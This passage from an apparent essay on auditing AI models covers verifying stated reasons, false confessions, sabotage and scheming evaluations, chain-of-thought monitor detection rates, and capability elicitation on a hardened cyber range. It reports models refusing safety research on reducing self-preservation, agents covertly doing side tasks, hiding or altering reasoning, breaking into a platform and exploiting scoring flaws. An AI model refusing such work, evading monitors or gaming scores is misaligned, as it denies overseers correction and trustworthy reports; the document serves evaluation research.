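The limit also covers only what the model writes. In their résumé experiment, Macar and colleagues found signs of bias in a model's decisions even though its individual traces looked reasonable. An auditor could find no bias in the reasoning under a hundred conditions, and the model could still be biased. To check a claim about bias, the auditor should change the name on the résumé and compare the decisions.

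### Why reruns don't count as conditions

So far, the calculation assumes that the auditor always notices the reason under a condition that can produce it. In practice, it may appear in only some of the runs. If it appears in a share r of them, and the auditor runs each of n conditions k times,

chance of seeing the reason = 1 − [1 − q × (1 − (1 − r)ᵏ)]ⁿ

Suppose that 20% of conditions can produce the reason, and that it appears in 10% of runs under those conditions. An auditor with a budget of 100 runs could spend it in several ways:

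| Conditions | Runs of each | Chance of seeing the reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% |
| 4 | 25 | 56% |
| 10 | 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 1 | 87% |

An auditor who runs one prompt a hundred times has an 80% chance of having picked a prompt that never produces the reason, and running it more times won't help. If the reason appears in none of the 100 runs, it probably appears in fewer than 3% of runs of that prompt. But the auditor has tried only one condition, so the upper limit on the share of conditions that produce the reason is 95%.

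A first search works best when the auditor spreads the runs across as many conditions as possible. This gives little information about how often the reason appears under any one condition, but the auditor can then rerun the conditions that produced it. Conditions that closely resemble one another add less evidence. If the reason depends on the scenario, ten paraphrases of one scenario provide little more evidence than one.

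### False confessions

Finding a reason in a model's explanation is strong evidence that the model used that reason only if the explanation wouldn't have included it otherwise. A leading question, for example, might produce an admission that isn't true of the model.

Researchers have often trained Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours for auditing experiments, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that it reports on itself unreliably. An auditor can't assume that false confessions are rare with a model like that.

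Trying more conditions makes this problem worse. If a model without the motive would confess in response to 2.5% of leading questions, ten independent questions have a 22% chance of producing at least one false confession. At a 20% rate, the chance is 89%. If an auditor asks a leading question in a hundred ways and reports the one confession, that confession may well be false.

The weight of a confession depends on a ratio:

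weight = p(confession | the model has the motive) / p(confession | it doesn't)

Suppose a model with the motive would confess half the time, and the auditor initially puts the chance that the model has it at 5%. If models without the motive confess 20% of the time, a confession has a weight of 2.5 and raises that chance to about 12%. If they confess 2.5% of the time, the weight is 20 and the chance rises to about 51%. Even then, the confession justifies further investigation rather than a verdict.

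Auditors can estimate the false-confession rate by including control questions. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to assume that the user was female or male, then asked whether the models knew the user's gender, and also the user's age or hair colour, which the training hadn't covered. An auditor could likewise ask about several motives that the model has no reason to have. If the model admits to those as readily as to the suspected motive, its confession is not evidence that it has the suspected motive.

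The auditor should also test the confession against the model's behaviour. A stated motive usually implies that the model would act differently in a different situation, which the auditor can set up.

### Looking for sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 act as research assistants inside an AI company. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5, the evaluator, played the user and made up the results of the assistant's tool calls. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research was about the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone.

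The audit found no confirmed sabotage. A grader model flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a subset of these, and every run they reviewed was a false alarm. In most of them, the assistant had made a poor choice but gave reasonable reasons for it.

Sonnet 4.5 and the new Opus did often refuse to help, and their explanations show why a stated motive needs checking. One of their objections was that a model shouldn't take part in training itself. If this had driven the refusals, the models should have refused less often when the research concerned a different model, but the overall refusal rate didn't change. The purpose of the research mattered much more. The models refused far more often when the aim was, for example, to reduce self-preservation than when it was to improve mathematics.

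The stated objection could still be sincere. The models may have had a different reason for refusing once that objection no longer applied. For example, Souly and colleagues point out that an assistant might see the other model as its replacement. But the result doesn't support a general claim that these models refuse because they would be training themselves.

The evaluator also influenced what the models objected to. Its original instructions gave finding misalignment as its ultimate goal, and it sometimes made harmless tasks look worse. For example, it turned a project to improve mathematics into one that taught models to solve homework problems instead of helping students learn, and the assistants sometimes refused that version. When the researchers removed this pressure, Sonnet refused less often but Opus refused slightly more.

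The evaluator could rewind a conversation and try again, so the researchers measured each outcome in three ways: whether it occurred in any branch, its average over all branches, and whether it occurred in the last branch. The first measure can support a claim that an outcome is possible, and the average can support a claim about how often it happens. The last branch tends to understate how often a model suspects a test, because the evaluator sometimes rewound when the model became suspicious.

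### Suspecting a test

Across all the scenarios, the new Opus mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. A model could also suspect a test without mentioning it, so Souly and colleagues asked models directly to tell simulated work from real work. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high.

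The absence of sabotage is therefore weaker evidence about real deployments than about these scenarios. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody would catch it. Adding more scenarios that look like tests wouldn't rule that out.

What a model writes about being tested can also depend heavily on the setup. In *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a July 2026 post, models received a memo about their situation. When the memo warned that the company logged and reviewed their actions, they mentioned a possible evaluation 60% to 87% of the time. With a more realistic note about a pre-launch check, they did so 0% to 40% of the time, based on only ten runs per model. Yet the models acted about the same whether they were led to believe they were in an evaluation or in deployment.

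Checking behaviour can also mislead an auditor who measures the wrong behaviour. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that its company was about to deploy a harmful AI system alongside it. A standard detector, which counted only secret sabotage, recorded a response in 12% of 60 runs. In the other 88%, Opus objected openly, which the detector counted as doing nothing. The researchers call Opus the most principled model in their comparison, but about seven runs still involved secret sabotage, enough to show that the behaviour can occur.

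A scoring bug in the same project also caused a false alarm. The scorer counted an empty file as a violation, which made OpenAI's o1 appear to misbehave much more often when it believed that nobody was watching. Of the 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives, and the apparent effect vanished once the researchers corrected the error. They found both errors by reading transcripts.

### Raw reasoning, a summary or nothing

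In the AISI study, Souly and colleagues found no mention by GPT-5 that it might be in a test. But they could not read its full chain of thought, as they could for the Claude models, and it wrote little visible text when using tools. They may have found no mentions only because they could not see all of its reasoning. What the developer lets an auditor read is therefore part of the elicitation condition, even if the model writes the same text either way.

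When one of the models trained by Cooney and colleagues translated an English message into French, its reasoning noted that the user was female, and it chose the feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and then did so. An auditor who read only that reply would have seen the denial but not the reasoning that contradicted it.

The researchers trained 13 such models and compared four kinds of lie detector. They scored each detector by averaging its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, while the other three, which used the models' internals or output probabilities, scored 0.50 to 0.65. The comparison favours the judge because the researchers had deliberately trained models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their reasoning. They conclude that current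 detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how much it helps a monitor to see a model's reasoning. It gave agents a main task and a secret side task, such as copying a phrase into a file, and used other models as monitors to look for signs of the side task. The detection thresholds let each monitor flag 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average if they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% if they could. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 72% and 78%.

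The improvement may have been smaller for Claude because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, but had GPT-5's raw reasoning. Claude may also have been easier to catch from its actions alone. The two models' runs weren't directly comparable either. These are corrected figures from July. METR had previously given GPT-5's rates as 30% and 88%, which made its reasoning look about twice as useful to a monitor.

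A better comparison would show the same judge each trace raw, summarized and with the reasoning removed. An auditor who sees only a summary can't tell whether a missing reason was absent from the original reasoning or only from the summary.

Auditors may have less evidence to use in future. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. According to the paper, the chain of thought is the most informative signal that monitors currently have. Watching a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but isn't enough by itself. Methods that examine a model's internals aren't yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. The experts disagreed about whether a model's behaviour is meaningful evidence when the opportunity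 to misbehave is staged, as in the AISI study. AISI's later tests, including those in which models left content out of their reasoning on request, suggest some of the deterioration has begun.

### Four claims about subversion

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, wants audits to focus on specific claims. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies try to verify or falsify the developers' safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently. They concern *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

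1. Training didn't encourage subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

These claims need different evidence. The first requires access to the training process, and a model's account of its own training can't replace that access. The second requires an auditor to try many conditions, so the detection arithmetic applies.

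The third claim is about what happened, so the auditor searches the company's records instead of sampling new conditions. One confirmed attempt refutes the claim, but a record without alerts supports it only if the fourth claim also holds. If monitors catch 80% of attempts, as they did when they could read GPT-5's reasoning in METR's experiment, two independent attempts would both go unnoticed 4% of the time. If they catch 52%, as they did without the reasoning, four independent attempts would all go unnoticed 5% of the time. METR's agents were following instructions to do a side task, so the rates for a model that subverts its developer on its own initiative could be quite different.

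Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months to examine all four areas. They will have the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under, which matters because readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing what the evaluators could see. The announcement also mentions earlier joint work in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight did affect their behaviour, so the result of the memo experiment may not hold elsewhere.

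Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an earlier verdict that is suitably narrow. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, Apollo reported no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Comparing models cancels errors that affect them all equally, but if the tests missed scheming in the older models, they could have missed it in Sol too.

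### Accountability after an incident

Stated reasoning may also become evidence in legal disputes. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't make systems more capable if doing so makes them harder to scrutinize. One incident it cites is a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

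The law often treats the same act differently depending on whether it was intentional. If an AI agent sent the police a false tip, investigators would want to know whether it mistook them for part of a simulation, and its reasoning might be the only record of this. That is a good reason to keep such records and make sure people can read them, though being the only record doesn't make the reasoning a reliable account of intent. Investigators can also ask what the company could have foreseen and whether it was monitoring its agents, without settling what the agent intended.

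Investigators may not be able to test the stated reason afterwards. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes METR and Redwood Research's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning but couldn't query the main model, and the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Without the model, nobody could rerun the episode with one factor changed, which is the kind of test a claim about a single act requires. Developers should keep any model involved in an incident available for testing, along with an original copy of its reasoning.

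### Choosing a verdict

An auditor should decide before the test how much variation is compatible with the claim. If the search never turns up the reason in question, the auditor should report an upper limit on how often it could still appear. Thirty conditions without the reason are just enough to support a claim that it appears in fewer than 10% of conditions. They would leave a claim of fewer than 1% undecided, and supporting that claim would take about 300.

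One confirmed instance is enough to establish that some user could bring out a behaviour, regardless of the results elsewhere. An auditor assessing a general claim about the reasons a model gives can choose among three verdicts. To call one of those reasons a motive, the auditor also needs to show that the model's behaviour changes when they change the factor the reason refers to.

| Verdict | When to reach it | Example of what to write |
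|---|---|---|
| Stable | The rate varies across randomly chosen conditions by no more than the agreed tolerance, and the result holds with a second suitable judge. | "Under 30 randomly chosen conditions, the model cited salary in 85% to 92% of traces." |
| Condition-dependent | The rate varies by more than the tolerance, and neither rerun noise nor judge error explains the difference. | "Models mentioned a possible evaluation in 60% to 87% of runs with an explicit memo, but in 0% to 40% with a realistic note." |
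| Undetermined | There were too few independent conditions, suitable judges disagreed, the model confessed to control behaviours about as often, or the auditor couldn't read the reasoning. | "GPT-5 never mentioned a test in its visible text, but we had no access to its reasoning." |

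## Measuring dangerous capabilities when the score depends on the elicitation

Averaging over admissible conditions works for a claim about the reasons a model usually gives. But a tester who wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network looks for the highest score a user with given resources could get, because an attacker who finds one prompt and scaffold that work will keep using them.

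Any score from a single elicitation is then a lower bound, since the model may have failed only because the tester asked badly. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better elicitation would have. Nobody can measure it fully, because an untried method may always work better. Published figures compare a weak method with the best one known.

### Gaps that researchers have measured

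Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems. With a simple scaffold that had two command-line tools, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages, the model solved about 33% of the problems. With the best known public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2%.

Some of that 29-point gap probably came from scaffolds designed with knowledge of the benchmark. The best ones often had separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again, which wouldn't help with most other tasks. For Cybench, a set of security problems, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a smaller gap by January 2026 (55% against 66%) than for software repair (54% against 87%). They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into raising Cybench scores. A small published gap may therefore reflect only a lack of effort to raise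 scores.

Comparing a simple scaffold with the top of a public leaderboard mixes the scaffold's effect with many other differences. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) made a more controlled comparison. GAIA is a set of questions that test general assistants on browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models tried 139 of the questions, three times each, with three scaffolds. In the first, known as ReAct, a single model alternated between reasoning and using tools. In the second, the same model acted as planner, actor and rater. In the third, the model wrote a full plan and then carried it out.

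The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. A software fault ended some of the Claude runs early, so the last two columns show the result with those runs counted as wrong and with them left out.

| Model | Easier questions, faults left out | Harder questions, faults counted as wrong | Harder questions, faults left out |
|---|---|---|---|
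| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Counting the faulty runs as wrong would have halved that gap, because the fault mostly affected the two most elaborate scaffolds.

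The comparison has weaknesses. ReAct had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor, so part of its disadvantage may come from the tools. Every model ran with its reasoning mode off. The gap is the highest score minus the lowest, so noise alone would make it positive, and GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may be little more than noise.

No scaffold was best for every model. On the easier questions, planning first gave GPT-5.5 its best result, 84.9%, but lowered Haiku's to 22.6%. A tester who tunes a scaffold on one model and reuses it on the rest will underestimate some of them. Starace also cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds, in which models' rankings were more stable than their scores. Stable rankings help in choosing between models, but a danger threshold usually concerns what one model can do, whatever its rank.

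In another 2026 study, by Gringras, which Starace cites, scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety once the format of the questions stayed the same. The study covered 62,808 runs of safety benchmarks with six leading models in four deployment configurations. Scaffolds may matter more on GAIA because a model can't browse the web or open a file without one, whereas many safety questions need only a written reply. Researchers can also mistake a change of format for an effect of the scaffold, for example if the software turns a multiple-choice question into an open one.

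### Scores that rise with spending

The computing budget is part of the elicitation too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable agents appear and how fast the best models seem to be improving. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 percent with more computing, and newer models gained more than older ones. A low cap can therefore understate how much newer models have improved.

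Earlier in 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, had concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks with a budget of 100 million tokens, the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

METR (2026) suggests checking how the score changes with spending before choosing a metric. If extra spending hardly changes the score, the raw score at a reasonable budget is enough. If the score keeps rising, the metric has to account for spending. A tester could, for instance, report success rates at 10, 50 and 100 million tokens, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

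### The best of many conditions

A maximum also depends on how many conditions the tester tried. Suppose a model's success rate varies between conditions along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest rate among k randomly chosen conditions is then, on average,

highest rate = μ + σ × m(k)

where m(k) is 0 for one condition, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. An average settles down as k grows, but a maximum keeps rising. Two equally careful testers can report different maximums just because one of them tried more conditions, so a best score means little unless the tester also states k.

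Even k is a rough measure of effort. An engineer who reads each failure and fixes its cause will usually get further in ten tries than one who varies the prompt at random. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one of its studies and put less effort into the others. Readers need to know about such differences in effort as well as k.

Choosing the winner by its score on the test tasks causes a further problem, because the winner will tend to be a condition that got lucky. If luck adds noise with standard deviation s to each score, then on average

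winner's score on the tasks used to choose it = μ + m(k) × √(σ² + s²)

winner's score on new tasks = μ + m(k) × σ² / √(σ² + s²)

The next table applies this to a hypothetical model with an average success rate of 40%, a standard deviation of 5 points between conditions, and 50 equally hard tasks run once under each condition. That makes s about 7 points.

| Conditions tried | Best true success rate | Winner's score on the tasks used to choose it | Winner's score on new tasks |
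|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 44% | 47% | 42% |
| 10 | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| 30 | 50% | 57% | 46% |
| 100 | 53% | 61% | 47% |

With ten conditions, the model solves 53% of the tasks under the highest-scoring condition but would solve only 45% of new tasks under it. The tester can avoid this overestimate by choosing the condition on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. That score, 45%, is still a lower bound on what the model can do, because the best of the ten conditions has a true rate of 48% and the tester has probably picked a different one.

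Testers also choose how many attempts to allow per task. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 65% of the time. The 65% figure is a fair measure of what a user could achieve if the user can tell which attempt worked, as an attacker who has gained access to a system usually can. If the user couldn't recognise the right answer among ten, a tester who picks it out using the answer key overstates what the user could achieve.

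### METR's separate development tasks

METR (2024) built its elicitation guidelines around this separation of tasks. The aim is to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without requiring the tester to do all that work first:

1. Train the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best available scaffold, including a command line and a way to manage long tasks.
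2. Run it on a set of development tasks, find the most important causes of failure and try to fix them.
3. Repeat until every major type of failure has had attention, or until the five most important have and new types keep appearing.
4. Run the model on the test tasks, correcting only the kinds of failure that the rules allow.

The rules depend on why the model failed.

| Type of failure | Example | On the test tasks |
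|---|---|---|
| Spurious, with an easy fix that works on almost any task | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real, with no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off, where a fix for one task may harm another | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and leave what remains |

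METR counts refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. That makes sense if the user might have the model's weights. But if the claim is about what customers can do through a chat window, refusals are part of what protects the public, and counting them as successes would not measure what those customers can do.

Testers should look more closely when a model scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, which suggests that they have fitted the scaffold to the development tasks. They should also do so when scores on a single task are erratic, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. METR also says that a tester's discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat should not lower the total score. This guards against developers that want their models to look less capable than they are.

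Evaluators can test the whole procedure by running it on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Good elicitation should recover the hidden ability without the password. METR suggests this check but doesn't require it.

At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, but they don't have to rule one out. As METR points out, another team might try 100 strategies and within a week find one that yields large gains. METR also called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three types of failure behave as described. The separation of tasks is better supported than the classification of failures, because choosing the strategy that scores best on a set of tasks tends to inflate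 its score on those tasks.

### The AISI protocol

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, summarises the UK institute's approach. It cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold. The techniques it covers include better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several responses, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise one another's work.

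The protocol is a checklist. Before the main experiment, researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot. They keep information about the test tasks from leaking into development, and they check whether the development and test tasks differ. During development, they look for egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that might help.

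Researchers then report what failed as well as what worked. AISI says this helps avoid duplicated effort, but the rule also matters for interpreting a maximum, because nobody can work out k without a record of the failed attempts.

AISI also uses elicitation to represent malicious users who differ in how well they can apply these techniques, how much they know about the subject and how much computing they can afford. For example, a test using a multi-agent scaffold that costs thousands of dollars a run reveals little about what a teenager with a subscription could do. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that are still developing, so two teams could follow it faithfully and still get different scores.

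### What Zero Energy established

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how many conditions a single result can depend on. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

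*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of the conditions from AISI's technical report, and *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) adds others. The last column gives each condition's likely effect compared with an attack on a real company using the public version of the model.

| Condition | In the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Switched off | Easier |
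| Starting point | More internal access than AISI intended, because of a setup error, but no login credentials | Easier |
| Defenders | Automated protection, with no person or AI responding | Easier |
| Software | One Windows protection off, and no updates from September 2026 or later | Easier |
| Network | Small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear |
| Help | No human guidance and no internet access | Harder |
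| Elicitation | Better scaffolding or a bigger budget might have improved results | Harder |

Thesis9 quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' ability in this simulation, where more elicitation could only have raised the best score found. The results are not necessarily a floor on what a member of the public could do to a real company, because four of the conditions made the task easier than such an attack would be. Because of the setup error, we also don't know whether the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

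Twelve successes in 12 runs support a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions, with 95% confidence. Sol's failures are weaker evidence of what it can do. Thesis9 notes AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its score of zero may partly reflect how the testers ran it.

The choice of run to report matters too. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article later gives the median as 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run shows what is possible, but someone planning a defence would also want to know the typical one. Zorz puts the median at 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 50 million would have stopped at least half of the runs before they finished, unless the model had worked differently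 under a tighter limit.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a conclusion that sounds different. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but did not find that it could successfully attack "fully hardened" ones. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, but the targets were different, so the word may cover different levels of protection. The scaffolds, budgets and starting points may also have differed. Without running one evaluator's setup on the other's targets, it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is due to the model.

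### Reading a failed run

Stated reasoning matters to these scores because evaluators use it to interpret failures. Suppose an agent stops halfway through a task and writes that it doesn't have permission to continue. It might lack the skill, it might be refusing, or a tool might be broken. AISI points out that a pass rate alone can't show whether further engineering would help, and that bugs can hide what a model can do. Evaluators therefore read the transcripts, which contain the agent's actions, the tools' output and whatever reasoning the developer makes available. AISI's case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and reported refusals, faulty tool use and distinctive kinds of failure.

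The same transcripts can produce different scores depending on how a reader judges the failures. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks. One reader decides that 20 of the failures were spurious, and another decides that 8 were. If they count those runs as successes, as METR allows, the first reports a score of 60% and the second 48%.

What the model writes can also vary with the prompt. An agent told to describe each obstacle before giving up will leave a fuller record than one without that instruction, and a different prompt might lead it to blame a tool where it had previously cited a rule. Sometimes the relevant text is missing. In the GAIA study, content filters blocked 28 runs, and the logs hadn't kept the models' thinking, so Starace couldn't tell what had triggered the blocks. A tester can check how much the labels vary by having two people label the same failures independently,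 and how much the model's explanations vary by rerunning some failed tasks under another prompt.

As with a stated motive, the tester can also check the reason against the model's behaviour. If the agent wrote that it lacked permission, the tester can grant permission and rerun the task. If the agent then succeeds, its earlier failure wasn't simply inability. If it fails again and gives a new reason, the first one was at best incomplete.

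The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which one model declined a task, saying it had no credentials, but a related model tuned for security work did the same task. Credentials therefore weren't necessary, and the first model's explanation wasn't a good reason to record that it lacked the ability. It may still have been unable to do the task, since the second model had different training.

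Testers need to read successful runs too. In July 2026, AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that exploits a flaw in the scoring may get full marks without showing the ability the task was meant to test. METR warns of memorised solutions and faulty scoring for the same reason, but it also requires testers to show evidence before they discard a high score, since a developer could otherwise dismiss every inconvenient success as a fluke.

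### What evaluators need from the developer

Much of this depends on the tester's access. Testers who suspect that a failure was a refusal need a version of the model without the safeguards, or permission to train the refusals away. If they can see only a summary of the reasoning, they may be unable to tell a refusal from a broken tool. METR adds that an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, and that active elicitation makes such an adjustment harder.

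Testing time also limits elicitation. Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, from 10 to 13 November. The median run took 15.4 hours, so only about six runs would fit in four days one after another. AISI completed 12, so it must have run several at once, and it could have gone through only a few rounds of studying a full run, changing the scaffold and trying again. Four days were enough here because the models succeeded, but if they had failed, that would have been weak evidence that they couldn't do the task.

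### Does strong elicitation exaggerate the risk?

One could object that these tests measure an unrealistic danger, because few attackers have weeks of engineering time, a model without safeguards and an unmonitored network. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that its method may overestimate a model's capabilities if testers wrongly treat real failures as spurious. Scaffolds tuned to a benchmark can also lead to overestimates. If every test uses the most generous conditions, models that differ a lot in ordinary use may get similar results.

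The objection is right about claims that don't specify a user. Zero Energy doesn't support a claim as broad as "The model can hack a hardened network." OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards, and Thesis9 reports that a more permissive version is meant for a smaller, monitored group of approved security users. Each group needs its own test. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for test environments with active defenders, which would address another part of the objection.

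But narrowing the claim is better than weakening the elicitation. A tester might try ten strategies in a month, while the users of a popular model together try far more, and once one user finds a method that works, others can copy it. A laboratory result can therefore understate what the public will eventually get the model to do, even when the test conditions were otherwise favorable to the model.

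The median run cost $168, so money was not much of an obstacle in this case either. A would-be attacker's main difficulties would be the safeguards and the defenders. Safeguards protect only while the developer controls the model. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag also held for GPT-6.2 Astra, a comparable model would be available without OpenAI's safeguards between March and June 2027. The lag could well be longer for abilities this advanced, but a test with the safeguards on would have given no warning.

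## Reporting elicitation variance

A tester may know how much a result depends on how it was elicited and still publish only a single number. Readers need more than that number, and what they need depends on the claim.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| How the model behaves in one deployment | The exact condition, the number of cases and runs, and the error from both |
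| How it behaves in general | The admissible conditions and how the tester chose them, the spread of results across them, and the variance components |
| That it lacks a capability | The best result, the number of conditions tried, the effort spent, and the kind of user whose means the test matched |

A general claim needs a list of the conditions tested, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a small spread in results means the model is steady or the tester tried twelve nearly identical prompts. A claim about what caused one answer needs only a description of the intervention that tested it.

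Testers usually pick judges and models deliberately, so a range of results across them is more useful than an average. An average over Young's three judges would mix a search for mentions of a hint with a judgment about whether the model relied on it, so it would measure neither. The tester should report which judge gave each figure. Similarly, an average over four hand-picked models is weak evidence about a fifth.

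Reports should also show how results vary with the scoring rule. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or scoring, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Readers need both figures and the reason for the difference.

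Claims that a model lacks an ability need the most detail about how hard the evaluators tried to elicit it. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives two examples from older models. Meta concluded from some cyber tests that its model had no dangerous abilities, but when other researchers improved the elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the same model.

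An adequate statement that a model lacks a capability might read, in an invented example: "Two engineers spent three weeks trying ten scaffolds on separate development tasks. The scaffold that did best on those tasks solved none of the 50 test tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per task. A small criminal group with programming access could put in about as much effort." With no successes in 50 tasks, the success rate with that scaffold is below 6%, at 95% confidence. The statement gives the number of scaffolds because the best score tends to rise as more are tried.

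The tester should also say whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. If it was, OpenAI recommends calling the result a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost per success when testers can repeat attempts. At $10 an attempt, a 2% success rate works out to about $500 per success.

### One result, reported well and badly

The entry below uses the invented example of a model whose reasoning was faithful on 63% of 400 items. The margins come from the earlier variance calculation, and the other details are also invented.

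| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Model A, version of 2 October 2026, gave the known cause of its answer as a reason in 63% of chains of thought. |
| Condition | Format C, exemplar set B, temperature 0.7, 8,000 thinking tokens, no tools. Tested 2–6 November 2026. |
| Items and runs | 400 questions, one trace each. No trace reached the token limit. |
| Judge | Judge 2, which read the whole chain of thought. Prompt and version attached. |
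| 95% margin for this prompt and judge | ±4.6 points |
| 95% margin for any admissible prompt, same judge | ±17 points |
| Admissible prompts | Four formats combined with three exemplar sets. All 12 prompts attached, with the reasons for treating them as the same question. |
| Pilot | 100 questions, run twice under each of the 12 prompts (2,400 traces) |
| Spread across prompts | Formats: 55%, 61%, 66%, 70%. Exemplar sets: 58%, 62%, 69%. |
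| Spread across judges | Judge 1: 56%. Judge 2: 63%. Judge 3: 70%. |
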